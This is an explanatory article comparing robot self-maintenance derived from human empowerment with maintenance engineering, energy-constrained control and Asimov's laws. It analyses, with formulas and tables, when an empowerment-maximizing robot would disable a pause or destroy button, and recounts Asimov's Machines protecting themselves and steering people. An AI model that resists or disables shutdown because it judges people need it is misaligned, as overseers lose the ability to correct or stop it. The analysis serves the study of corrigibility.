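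A robot usually plans again after each step. If it looks 6 steps ahead, it makes the same comparison each time and keeps postponing the repair until it breaks down. It works for 19 steps on average, however long the person lives there. A robot that looks 7 steps ahead works for 999 steps out of 1,000.

When failure is less likely, the horizon must be longer for repair to be worthwhile. If the worn robot has a 1% chance of failing per step, repair first becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 14 steps. If the chance is 0.1%, the horizon must be 45 steps. So a robot with a short horizon will neglect the slow kinds of wear that are easiest to deal with early.

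Charging works the same way, except that a battery runs down predictably. Suppose the charger is 2 steps away, the robot has 2 steps of charge left, and charging takes 4 steps. If the robot stays, it works for 2 more steps and then stops for good. If it goes to charge, it is away for 8 steps, including the way back. Both plans give 2 working steps at a horizon of 10 steps, and charging first gives more at any longer horizon. A robot with a horizon shorter than 10 steps stays beside the person until its battery is empty.

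Heitzig and Potham have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor, $\gamma_r$. If their uncertainty setting $\rho$ is 1, long-term power *L* can be worked out one step at a time:

$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]$$

Here *s'* is the next state, and the expression on the left is the total expected penalty from now on. For the worn robot, repair lowers this penalty whenever $\gamma_r$ is above about 0.80. The size of *d* cancels here too, because *d* affects the penalty only in the steps when the robot is out of action. With the values used earlier (3 bits with the robot, 1 bit without it, and $\gamma_r$ = 0.99), *L* is about −3.7 if the robot repairs itself and −5.5 if it doesn't.

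### A model that leaves out the robot's own failure

If the robot's model has no broken state, it predicts 20 working steps without repair and 19 with it. A longer horizon doesn't make repair look worthwhile, because repair always appears to waste one step. The wheeled robot that followed a co-worker had a learned model of this kind, which could not represent a flat battery.

A robot cannot learn enough about breakdown from its own experience alone, because it has no record of breaking down until it does, and after a permanent breakdown it can no longer learn. Designers have to supply the information from other machines or from engineering tests.

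Heitzig and Potham suggest one way to include the possibility of the robot's failure in its model of the world. They wrap a learned world model in a second model, in which the robot may become defunct at any step with some fixed probability and does nothing from then on. They intend this to stop the robot from making people too dependent on it, and it gives the robot a reason to teach people skills or leave them with tools. However, it gives the robot no reason to repair itself, because the probability is the same whatever the robot does. Upkeep follows only if the probability of failure rises with wear and falls after maintenance.

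*When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) gives some evidence of what a model of failure adds, from robots that explore dangerous places. It measures success by the information that the robot collects, and a breakdown ends all further sensing. The experiments kept the sensors, the possible paths and the model of physical risk the same, and changed only the formula for ranking paths. Rankings that took account of risk could preserve the information actually gathered, because the robot avoided failing early. But the designers chose how sensitive the formula was to risk, so the experiments don't show that caution would emerge from the goal of gathering information alone.

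### Plans that cannot react

Salge and Polani point out that the usual way of computing empowerment considers only fixed sequences of actions, chosen at the start of the horizon, and where they lead. Nobody in the calculation can respond to what happens along the way. Much of a helpful robot's value lies in its responses, so the calculation can underestimate the robot's contribution.

In the house, suppose the robot can open any one of the 6 rooms that the person can't open alone, whenever the person asks. The person can then choose among all 8 rooms, which is 3 bits. If the robot's actions have to be fixed in advance, it opens one particular door, and the person can choose among 3 rooms, or about 1.6 bits. The robot's contribution then seems to be 0.6 bits instead of 2. The robot would still make a repair that takes only its own time, but it would turn down the part that takes 10 bits from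 people, because it would expect the part to save them only 4.

The robot also can't plan to wait for a warning, because a fixed sequence of actions can't include a repair that depends on one. Suppose a light comes on at the start of any step in which the worn robot would otherwise break down, and a repair in that step prevents the breakdown. The best plan is to work until the light comes on, then repair. Over 20 steps, this gives 19.4 working steps on average, more than repairing straight away. It also beats neglect once the horizon reaches 2 steps, whereas repairing straight away does so only at 7. A robot that plans fixed sequences therefore needs a longer horizon before it will look after itself.

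A designer can avoid part of the problem by writing a fixed reaction into the model, as Salge and Polani did with the simulated robot that copies a person's movements. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids it more generally because it is calculated state by state, and in each state the person and the robot can act on what has happened so far.

### Maintenance as a decision problem

Engineers have long planned maintenance by comparing possible futures. They often use a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and each step has a cost or a reward. In the repair example, the state is the robot's condition, the actions are working and repairing, and the reward is people's empowerment.

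*Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine component that wears by a random amount in each period and fails when its total wear passes a set level. At the start of each period, someone decides whether to keep or replace the component. A planned replacement has a fixed cost, and a failure adds a further cost. A worn component also costs more to run, for instance because it uses more energy or produces less. The aim is to minimize the long-run average cost.

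If everyone knows how the component wears and can observe its condition, the best policy is to replace it once its wear exceeds a fixed threshold. Replacing it too early wastes working life and materials, and replacing it too late risks a failure. Moradi and colleagues trace this approach to work from the 1960s, including Derman's papers of 1963.

The same kind of threshold follows from people's options. In the repair example with a horizon of 20 steps, repair is worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches about 0.5% per step, if it takes only the robot's time. If the repair also reduces people's empowerment by 10 bits and the robot contributes 2 bits, the threshold is about 3.5%. Money affects these figures only through what people could otherwise have done with it.

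Components of the same type wear at different rates, and nobody knows a particular component's rate in advance. Moradi and colleagues' method starts with the manufacturer's data on the whole population and refines its estimate of the component's rate from sensor readings. It then sets a safety margin below the failure level for that component and adjusts the margin as more readings arrive. The researchers proved that the method's cost approaches that of an ideal decision maker who knows the true rates, as the failure level and the costs grow in proportion and the estimates converge on the true values. A robot could use a similar method to estimate wear in its own joints, and the population data would cover breakdowns it has never had.

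A robot that maximized people's average empowerment over an unlimited future would avoid the neglect of repairs that a short horizon causes. It would accept the one-step repair at any failure rate above zero.

The cost of starting a repair also affects its timing. *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (2024) gives an example with two machines that share this cost. A machine on its own should get maintenance when its wear reaches level 15, but when one visit can serve both machines, it's sometimes best to maintain both before they reach that level. Likewise, a robot already at its charger or open on a workbench has a reason to deal with small faults that would not justify a separate stop.

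### Survival as a constraint

Engineers who build robots for months of unattended work often make survival a condition that every action has to meet, instead of calculating what the robot's survival is worth. *Robot ecology* (2018) calls such conditions "survival constraints", by analogy with the limits that an environment places on an animal. Magnus Egerstedt, who has led much of this work, told Tech Briefs that for these robots, survival "matters more than whatever primary objective" they have. He was describing SlothBot, a solar-powered robot that hangs from cables in the treetops and moves only when it needs to.

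Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, argue that control built around a goal may not suit long deployments, because conditions change. A year later, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, turned the idea into a general recipe for tasks that last longer than a battery. At each moment, the robot solves

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\min} \le E \le E_{\text{chg}}$$

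Here $\hat{u}$ is the motor command the task calls for, $u$ is a command the robot could give instead, and *E* is the energy in its battery. The robot follows the task as closely as it can while keeping *E* between a minimum and a maximum. With plenty of charge, it does the task. As the charge runs low, this constraint forces it towards a place where it can recharge.

Notomista and Egerstedt enforce the limit with a control barrier function, which is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety. The controller allows only commands that slow the robot's approach to that edge enough to keep it from crossing. They also assume that the battery always drains at its fastest possible rate, so the real robot has more energy than the calculation predicts. They tested the method on exploration and surveillance, in simulation and with a team of wheeled robots.

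The robot has to start back while it can still reach the charger. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a condition under which each robot always has enough energy to reach a charging station with some in reserve. Most earlier controllers estimated that energy from the straight-line distance. Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control*, instead plan a route around obstacles and forbidden areas and calculate the energy needed for that route.

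These controllers don't need a model of people or a long horizon, so they would send the short-sighted robot to its charger in time, and they work in an empty house. But they protect only what the designers wrote into the condition. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) reports a simulation in which six robots had to keep their charge above a minimum. Five did, but the sixth failed away from its charging station and could not get back.

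A reason to charge that is derived from human empowerment can be outweighed, unlike a strict energy constraint. Suppose the robot's battery is at the minimum while it is holding open a door that is the person's only way out. If the robot leaves, the person is trapped and their empowerment falls from 3 bits to zero for the next 20 steps, a loss of 60 bits. If it stays until its battery is empty, the person gets out but loses the robot, which lowers their empowerment by 2 bits per step, or 40 bits over the same period. A robot that reasons from human empowerment would behave like one with a strict energy constraint on an ordinary day, but here it stays at the door while the other goes to the charger.

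| Situation | Energy constraint | Upkeep derived from human empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, person can spare the robot | Charges | Charges, if the horizon is long enough |
| Battery low, leaving would trap the person | Charges | Stays |
| Robot's model of the person fails | Charges | May neglect itself |
| Nobody will need the robot again | Charges | Has no reason to charge |

A limit on battery energy also takes robots away from their work. In the simulation with six robots, energy limits moved them away from the positions that their tasks required. A designer who sets such a limit accepts that loss in advance, without asking each time whether the robot's charge is worth the lost work to anyone. The limit at least gives the robot no reason to resist being switched off, since that doesn't drain the battery.

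Some of Egerstedt's more recent work weighs one robot's survival against other aims. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a rule from biology about when an animal should accept a disadvantage to help a relative. They define a robot's "fitness" by how productive it is at its tasks rather than whether it survives. UCI Samueli School of Engineering's *Inspirations from Nature* (2025) describes robots in Egerstedt's laboratory that risk running out of battery to collect information for another robot while they map an area together. This work comes closer to deriving self-maintenance from another aim, because it values a robot's survival for what the robot contributes. But the robot contributes to a team of robots and their tasks, whereas human empowerment counts only what people can do.

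### When nobody benefits

According to UCI Podcast's *Taking It Easy*, some slow robots complete their missions by staying inactive for long periods, which keeps them working for longer. An idle household robot also has reason to maintain itself if someone will need it later. That reason is stronger than when it is in use, because the repair takes no one's time. In the repair example, if the person is out for the first step, repair is the better choice from a horizon of 2 steps instead of 7. A robot that reasons from human empowerment will therefore charge and repair itself while people are asleep or away, without a rule about when to do so.

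The horizon still has to extend to when the person returns, as it did for the robot at the top of the stairs. A discount factor avoids the horizon's sharp cut-off, but the differences between scores shrink the later the person returns.

An obsolete robot contributes nothing because people have the same options without it. If a stair lift and automatic doors let the person reach all 8 rooms alone, *x* rises to 3 bits and *d* falls to zero. The robot then has no reason to maintain itself, and it has a reason not to if its upkeep uses resources that people could use for something else.

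Replacement leads to the same result when the new robot does everything the old one did and never fails. If the new robot can fail, the old one is still useful as a spare. Suppose the person has two worn robots, each with a 5% chance of failure per step, and either one can provide all the help the person needs. Repairing the first robot gains 3.6 steps of help over a horizon of 20, compared with 6.8 if it were the only one. Repair also becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon, starting at 4 steps, because the second robot covers for the first during the repair. But if the repair takes more than 3.6*d* bits of empowerment from people, they do better without it.

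The calculation doesn't favour this robot over another that would do the same job. If buying a new machine reduces people's empowerment by 6 bits, repairing the robot reduces it by 10, and both would serve people equally well, the robot should recommend the new machine. Engineers reason the same way when they decide when to replace a pump, except that the robot takes part in the decision and the pump doesn't.

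An abandoned robot can't change anyone's options, so it has no reason to charge, repair itself or look for a new owner. It also has no reason to stop, so if it chooses at random among actions with equal scores, as Heitzig and Potham's robot would, it may keep moving until its battery runs out. If the former owner still pays for its electricity, however, each charge slightly reduces what that person can do with their money, so the robot has a reason not to charge.

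## Asimov's Third Law and instrumental self-care compared

A robot that looks after itself only for people's sake has no reason to charge its battery once nobody will need it. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots would keep charging, because the Third of his Three Laws of Robotics requires them to protect themselves whether or not anyone needs them. The Third Law yields to the First, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, and to the Second, which requires it to obey any order that doesn't break the First.

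Asimov first stated the three laws together in *Runaround* (1942). According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he had introduced the First Law by itself a year earlier, in "Liar!". In 1985 he added a Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole and outranks the others. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists both versions among handwritten rule sets for robots. In the version with the Zeroth Law, the robot's own existence comes fourth.

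### The reason behind the Third Law

Asimov thought the laws were obvious. In a commentary for a home-computer magazine, COMPUTE!'s *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), he wrote that they apply to every tool. People give a knife a handle so that it doesn't cut their fingers, and a sharp edge so that it works, as long as the edge is safe. They make it of tough material so that it doesn't snap or go dull, as long as this doesn't make it less safe or effective. Asimov saw the same order of priorities in the United States Constitution, whose framers wanted it first to prevent tyranny, then to respond to people's needs, and then to last.

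Asimov called the three requirements safety, effectiveness and durability. Salge and Polani call them safety, compliance and robustness. "Compliance" suits robots better than "effectiveness" because robots, unlike knives, can take orders. But a compliant robot is not always effective. If someone orders it to wade into a pond for a ball, it complies, and becomes useless when water reaches its circuits.

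Asimov gave an instrumental reason for durability when he asked what use a knife would be if it broke. The Third Law, as he worded it for robots, omits that reason, so it applies even to a robot that nobody has any use for. According to *Three Laws of Robotics*, an encyclopedia article, he restored the reason in a later version for tools, which says a tool must stay intact during use unless its use or people's safety requires its destruction, as when an electrical fuse melts.

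The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further, calling the Third Law "strictly unnecessary" for a machine whose only purpose is to realise human preferences, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, such a machine attaches no value to its own existence but would still avoid damage. This is the same argument as Salge and Polani's conjecture, with preferences in place of empowerment.

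### A robot that circles a pool

In Asimov's *Runaround*, the engineers Powell and Donovan are at an abandoned mining station on Mercury. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing. The engineers need selenium to repair the banks, and only their robot, Speedy, can fetch it. Donovan sends Speedy to the nearest selenium pool with a casual order. Five hours later Speedy still hasn't returned, and the map shows it circling the pool.

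Powell works out that Speedy's makers strengthened its Third Law because the robot cost as much as a battleship. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance, the unusually strong Third Law exactly balances the unusually weak order, so Speedy keeps circling the pool at that distance.

A simple formula shows why the engineers' first remedy fails. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *q*, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of *s*/*r*², where *r* is its distance from the pool. The two balance at

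$$r = \sqrt{s/q}$$

The engineers throw down jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more of the corrosive gas in the heat. This raises *s*, so Speedy backs away to a wider circle. When the gas drifts off, *s* falls and Speedy returns to the old circle. Powell realises that they can only move the point of balance. He then walks into the sun until he is close to death, and the First Law, which overrides the other two, makes Speedy rescue him. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and the trip takes 42 minutes.

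In "Runaround", the laws work like the terms of a weighted sum, except for the First, which always takes priority. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have obeyed even a casual order and walked into the gas. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers strengthened the Third Law, which in effect gave the robot a large self-preservation term. A robot that combines human and robot empowerment could get stuck in the same way if it only chooses the next step with the highest score, because each step towards the pool would lower one term as much as it raised the other.

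A robot guided by the engineers' long-run empowerment would compare the outcomes of whole trips. It would have a strong reason to stay intact until it had delivered the selenium, because it couldn't deliver any if it dissolved at the pool. It would also have a strong reason to try one of the two other pools the engineers knew of, since they would otherwise die within days. But it would need to know what the selenium was for, which Donovan's order didn't mention. Without knowing that, it might value the errand as little as Speedy did.

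### Machines that preserve themselves for people

Asimov (1950) collected this story with eight others in *I, Robot*. Much of the book explores what happens when people change the strength or order of the laws, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", the laws are unchanged, but the machines still protect themselves.

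Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world's economy. Small things have started to go wrong. A canal is two months late, and a mercury mine is producing too little. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds that the people involved belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society.

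Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells Byerley that his plan won't work. The Machines obey the First Law, but because they serve everyone, for them it forbids harm to humanity. Economic disruption would do the most harm, and destroying the Machines would be its most likely cause. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she says. She thinks the Machines caused the small failures themselves to reduce their opponents' influence. One man loses his factory and gets a lesser job in another, and an engineer loses his post on the canal. Calvin admits that she is guessing, because when Byerley asked the Machine about the problem, it answered only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

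In her argument, the Machines' self-preservation comes from the First Law rather than the Third, so it outranks the Second, and an order to shut down would no longer be enough to stop them. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from a robot that people depend on heavily, although the objective they give it is to preserve people's power rather than to prevent harm.

That difference matters for how the Machines protect themselves. Calvin explains that each Machine learns how an executive tends to disobey and adjusts its advice so that the disobedience leads to the intended result. An executive might surprise the Machine once, but its next answers would correct for that. Over a long horizon, the executive's choices then make little difference to the economy, so the executive has little empowerment there. Byerley protests that people have lost their say in their own future. A robot that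 maximized human empowerment might still protect itself, but it would count this loss of control against the Machines' method. Salge makes the same distinction in Quanta Magazine, where he recalls a book by Asimov in which the robots end up putting everyone in safe containers, which may keep people from harm but leaves them few options.

### A scratch or all the robots

Salge and Polani use a thought experiment to show what is wrong with strictly ranking Asimov's laws. A robot can either give one person a minor injury, such as a scratch, or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful. On a strict interpretation of the laws, the robot must avoid the scratch. Salge and Polani think some harms are small enough that most people would accept them to prevent such a loss.

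A strict ranking can't express that trade-off, because any difference under a higher law, however small, decides the matter. A weighted sum can, but somebody has to choose the weights, so Salge and Polani look for the trade-off in the consequences instead. Losing robots would deprive people of their help, leave fewer robots to prevent injuries, and require a great deal of human work to rebuild them. A robot that looked far enough ahead would see all of this as a loss of human empowerment, the same quantity that the scratch reduces.

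For example, suppose that robots add 2 bits to a person's empowerment at every step and that people would need 100 steps to rebuild them. The person would lose 200 bits if the robots were destroyed. A scratch that lowers the person's empowerment by 0.1 bits for 10 steps takes away only 1 bit, so a robot would cause the scratch if that prevented the loss of the robots. It would not cause an injury that took away more than 200 bits. If robots were of no use to anyone, it would not cause even a scratch to save them. This limit follows from what people stand to lose, so no designer has to set it.

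The limit also rises with the number of people who use robots. If a thousand people each stood to lose 200 bits, a robot that added up everyone's empowerment could justify an injury that ruined one person's life. Asimov's strict ranking forbids that, and many people would think it should. Calvin's Machines fall somewhere in between, since she believes they may harm one person only minimally, and only to save a greater number.

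The First Law could also lead to the scratch if a robot counted later injuries. Asimov's robots may not let people come to harm through inaction, and without robots, some people would eventually come to harm. The robot would then break the First Law whatever it did, and the law has no rule for weighing a certain scratch now against a likely injury next year. The time horizon therefore matters under Asimov's laws too, but the laws don't specify one.

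### Five cases

The two approaches differ most clearly when applied to the same robot. In the table below, a person has 3 bits of empowerment with the robot's help and 1 bit without it, as in the house with eight rooms. The middle column assumes a strict ranking of the laws and a First Law that covers only immediate harm.

| Case | Asimov's laws | Self-care derived from human empowerment |
|---|---|---|
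| A trivial order would wreck the robot | Obeys | Usually refuses or suggests another way |
| A rescue would cost the robot | Rescues | Rescues, unless others would lose more |
| Obsolete robot told to scrap itself | Obeys | Obeys, if it knows that it is obsolete |
| No people left to serve | Protects itself indefinitely | Has no reason to, unless people may return |
| Robot with an identical spare | Protects itself as before | Has little or no reason to put itself first |

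Asimov's robot goes into the pond for a ball when ordered to, because the Second Law outranks the Third. A robot that reasons from human empowerment compares how much empowerment the person would lose without the ball and without the robot. If having the ball adds 0.1 bits per step, that comes to 2 bits over 20 steps, while losing the robot would remove 40 bits, so the robot stays on the bank or looks for a net.

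But the ability to send the robot into the pond is an option too, and it gives the person 9 outcomes to choose from instead of 8. This raises their empowerment from 3 bits to about 3.17, as long as they don't use the option. Before the person gives the order, their empowerment is therefore higher if the robot would obey it, but once they give it, their empowerment is higher if the robot refuses.

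*AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system that uses large AI models to direct many robots, swaps Asimov's Second and Third Laws, so that a robot's self-protection comes before obedience. It does this because people were asking for tasks that could endanger the robots. The swap protects robots from such requests, but read literally, it also requires a robot to refuse an order to scrap itself, even if it is of no use to anyone.

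Asimov's laws require a robot to rescue a person in danger, even if the rescue destroys the robot. A robot that maximizes human empowerment would do the same if it served only that person, who has 1 bit of empowerment after such a rescue and none if they die. But if the robot serves a household of five and one of them is drowning, a rescue that destroys the robot leaves the five with 1 bit each, or 5 in total. If the robot stays on the bank, the other four keep 3 bits each, or 12 in total. A robot that maximized the sum of their empowerment would therefore let the person drown.

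That answer changes if the household can replace the robot. After a rescue, the total is 5 bits per step until the new robot arrives and 15 from then on, compared with 12 at every step if the person drowns. Rescue is better as long as the replacement arrives within the first 30% of the horizon. Over the rest of a person's life, a wait of a few weeks hardly affects the comparison. But a robot that looks only 20 steps ahead would let the person drown if the replacement took 7 steps. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives extra weight to whoever has least power, which also favours the rescue. Without a replacement, the weight $\xi$ would have to be above about 2.3 for the robot to choose the rescue, if death counts as zero bits. A First Law that requires the rescue is safer here than a calculation that depends on the right horizon and weights.

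If a stair lift and automatic doors have made the robot obsolete, both Asimov's robot and the empowerment robot scrap themselves when told to. Until then, Asimov's robot keeps charging and repairing itself, even if its owner pays for the electricity, while the empowerment robot has no reason to. If the empowerment robot doesn't know about the stair lift, it has a reason to resist the order, because it believes the person will lose 2 bits of empowerment at every step without it. Asimov's robot obeys without having to know whether it is useful.

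A machine that served preferences, as Russell proposes, could treat the order as evidence that the person no longer wants the machine. Empowerment counts a person's options whether or not the person wants them, so the robot can infer little from the order about what the person would lose.

With nobody left to protect or obey, a robot following Asimov's Third Law must maintain itself for as long as it can, using whatever materials it finds. A robot that reasons from human empowerment has a reason to do so only if people might return. If its upkeep takes nothing from anyone, even a tiny chance of their return is enough, provided that its planning horizon reaches that far. It should therefore maintain itself in a house that merely seems abandoned. The Third Law is more dependable here because it doesn't require the robot to judge whether anyone will return.

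Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence, so two identical robots with one replacement part between them would each have a duty to keep it, unless someone told them what to do. Two robots that reasoned from human empowerment would put the part wherever it helped people most, and if it made no difference, neither would have a reason to compete for it. For the same reason, such a robot has little to gain from resisting shutdown when a good replacement robot is available, so designers may find it useful to provide one.

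### Handing over control

In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, argue that Asimov's laws put responsibility in the wrong place. They point out that a robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is responsible for the harm it does. They wrote three replacement laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to people according to their roles.

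Under Asimov's Second Law, robots obey any human being, so a passer-by could order one to scrap itself. Murphy and Woods's second law addresses this problem. A robot following it might ignore a hacker, and might ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order.

Murphy and Woods also found that many real robots had too little self-protection. The inexpensive Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs that it could fall down, but many costly commercial robots of the time had no comparable protection. Bomb-disposal robots depended for everything on a remote operator, who might be tired or overloaded and saw the scene only after a delay. Murphy and Woods compare this to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to write software that blocks dangerous movements unless the operator explicitly orders them. Murphy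 and Woods suspect that customers underestimated how often things go wrong and so didn't want to pay for the extra sensors.

Their third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to other agents. In a university news release, *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods gives the example of a robot that shouldn't drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge". At the pond, such a robot would stop at the water's edge and let the person take over, and they could drive it in if they still wanted the ball.

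However, control doesn't always go to the person. Murphy and Woods accept that when there is too little time for a human to react, a pilot may be unable to override software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. Designers have to identify such situations in advance and decide who takes control in each.

To hand a problem over to people, a robot must be able to reach them. Speedy couldn't have asked for help from the pool, because it was seventeen miles away and radio on the sunlit side of Mercury worked over no more than two. Murphy and Woods complain that it was not yet standard for a robot to return home when it loses its signal. Doing so would have brought Speedy back to the engineers.

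Their law needs no estimate of anyone's empowerment, so it works with a short horizon and a poor model of people. But it has the same gap as the Third Law when nobody is there to take control. An abandoned robot would go on protecting itself, because the law doesn't connect its survival to whether anyone needs the robot.

### What the Third Law does better

Salge and Polani's objection that the laws depend on language is much weaker than it was in 2017, because language models can now interpret such rules. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes the Three Laws word for word in a prompt that asks a model whether an answer complies with all of them, violates any, or is ambiguous. The laws are still ambiguous, since even people argue in court about what counts as harm, but with a written law people can at least see which words they disagree about.

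The Third Law is also easier to test. An owner can tell the robot to switch itself off, or to do something that would damage it without endangering anybody, and any refusal is a fault. If a robot derives its self-care from human empowerment, a refusal may be a fault, or it may be correct for reasons the owner can't see. To tell which, a tester would need to know the robot's horizon, its estimate of its own contribution, and its predictions about everyone it serves.

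Roger Clarke calls Asimov's laws "simple and straightforward" and notes that they appear to secure people's control over robots, although difficulties arise in the stories. As long as the laws are strictly ranked, the Third Law never gives a robot a reason to disobey. A thoughtless order can therefore destroy a useful machine, but the owner can usually repair or replace it. A robot that wrongly believes people can't manage without it is harder to deal with, because it has a reason to resist the people who could correct its mistake.

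A robot may also have reasons outside the Third Law to stay in operation. Salge and Polani mention cases where someone tries to switch off a robot that is performing a vital function, and an immediate shutdown would harm a person. Asimov's robot would then refuse to stop, because the First Law overrides human orders.

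## Why a robot that people depend on protects itself

A robot whose objective has no term for itself may still refuse to be stopped if people depend on it. It would do so for the same reason that it keeps its battery charged, which is also why the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" protect themselves. Heitzig and Potham (2026) model a robot with two buttons and work out in Proposition 10 when this would happen.

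### A pause button and a destroy button

The first button pauses the robot, and a second press restarts it. The second button permanently destroys the robot. One person can press the buttons, but the robot can disable either one.

As before, the person has *y* bits with the robot running and *x* bits without it. Each working button adds one bit, because it gives the person one more yes-or-no choice. With both buttons working, the person has *y* + 2 bits while the robot runs and *x* + 2 bits during a pause. Destroying the robot leaves the person with *x* bits, because the buttons are lost with it.

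At each step, the robot expects the person to choose a pause with probability *p* and destruction with probability *q*. These probabilities are fixed and don't depend on the robot's actions or the person's reasons. If the destroy button is disabled, a pause ends at the next step with probability 1 − *p*, so most pauses last a single step when *p* is small.

The robot compares three policies. Let *a*(*I*) be the penalty for one step in which the person has *I* bits, and let γ be the robot's discount factor, $\gamma_r$ in the earlier formulas. If the robot disables both buttons, the value of its policy is

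$$W_0 = -\frac{a(y)}{1-\gamma}$$

If it leaves only the pause button working, the value is

$$W_1 = -\frac{(1-\gamma p)\,a(y+1) + \gamma p\,a(x+1)}{1-\gamma}$$

If it leaves both working, the value is

$$W_2 = -\frac{(1-\gamma p)\,a(y+2) + \gamma p\,a(x+2) + \gamma q\,\dfrac{a(x)}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

In $W_0$ the person has *y* bits at every step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up all the discounted steps. In $W_1$ the person has an extra bit throughout, but a share γ*p* of the weight falls on pauses, when the robot gives no help. The last term in the numerator of $W_2$ is the penalty for staying at *x* bits forever once the person destroys the robot. The robot chooses the policy with the highest value, which is the one closest to zero.

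For most settings, $W_1$ is highest, so the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. If the person would hardly ever press either button, the robot leaves both working. If the person would press pause at nearly every step, the robot disables both, unless its contribution *d* = *y* − *x* is less than one bit. In that case, a paused robot with a working button leaves the person with *x* + 1 bits, more than the *y* bits they would have with no buttons.

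Heitzig and Potham also give a numerical example with *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and γ = 0.99. In this example, the robot allows pausing only if *p* is below about 1/11. Above that, it expects the person to lose more from the pauses than they gain from being able to pause.

### Rechecking the limit on pauses

The proof uses the penalty $a(I) = I^{\alpha}$, where α = −ξη is negative and combines the objective's aversion to inequality and to variation over time. The paper's main equations imply a different penalty, $2^{\alpha I}$, because the penalty there is $2^{-\eta P}$ and aggregate power *P* is ξ*I* when there is only one person.

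The first form fits the 2025 version of the theory, in which *x* and *y* counted the goals a person could reach and each button added one goal. Since *k* goals amount to log2 *k* bits, $2^{\alpha \log_2 k}$ is the same as $k^{\alpha}$. In the 2026 version, *x* and *y* are measured in bits and each button adds a whole bit, but the penalty is unchanged. In the numerical case, the robot contributes only 0.15 bits if 100 and 90 are numbers of goals, but 10 bits if they are already in bits.

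The limits that follow from the main equations are this reference's own calculation. Let $r = 2^{-\xi\eta}$, the factor by which one more bit of power shrinks the penalty. Putting $r^I$ in place of $I^{\alpha}$ in $W_0$ and $W_1$, and dividing by $r^y$, shows that the robot allows pausing only if

$$(1-\gamma p)\,r + \gamma p\,r^{1-d} < 1$$

which rearranges to

$$\gamma p < \frac{1-r}{r^{1-d}-r}$$

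Under the main equations, the limit therefore depends on *d* and *r* but not on *x* and *y* separately. The table gives the largest γ*p* at which the robot still allows pausing. The middle column is the approximation that Heitzig and Potham derive from their own penalty for large *x* and *y*.

| Robot's contribution *d* (bits) | Penalty in the proof, about 1/*d* | Penalty from the main equations, *r* = 1/2 |
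|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With *r* = 1/2, every lost bit doubles the penalty, so a pause that removes 10 bits makes that step about a thousand times worse. Under the proof's penalty, the same loss counts as roughly a tenth of the person's 100 bits. In the numerical case, the robot would therefore disable the pause button if it expected the person to press it more than about once in 1,000 steps with *r* = 1/2, compared with once in 11 under the proof's penalty.

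The two columns agree when the aversion settings are close to zero, because the second limit then approaches 1/*d*. Raising the settings lowers this limit. With ξη = 2, it is 0.05 instead of 0.14 for a contribution of 3 bits. By choosing higher settings to protect people from falling to very low power, the designers also make the robot quicker to disable the button.

Longer pauses also lower the limit on *p*. In the house with eight rooms, *d* is 2 bits, so with γ = 0.99 the robot allows pausing for *p* up to about 0.34. If a pause instead lasted ten steps on average, the limit would be about 0.055. An owner who switches the robot off for the night is therefore more likely to lose the button than one who stops it briefly to let someone pass.

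### Why destruction is worse than a pause

The robot treats the two buttons differently because the person can undo a pause but not destruction. The house example, with *y* = 3, *x* = 1, *p* = *q* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, shows how much this matters. The total penalties, which are the *W* values without their minus signs, are as follows.

| Buttons the robot leaves working | Penalty in the proof (α = −1) | Penalty from the main equations (*r* = 1/2) |
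|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Pause only | 25.2 | 6.4 |
| Both | 59.9 | 26.5 |

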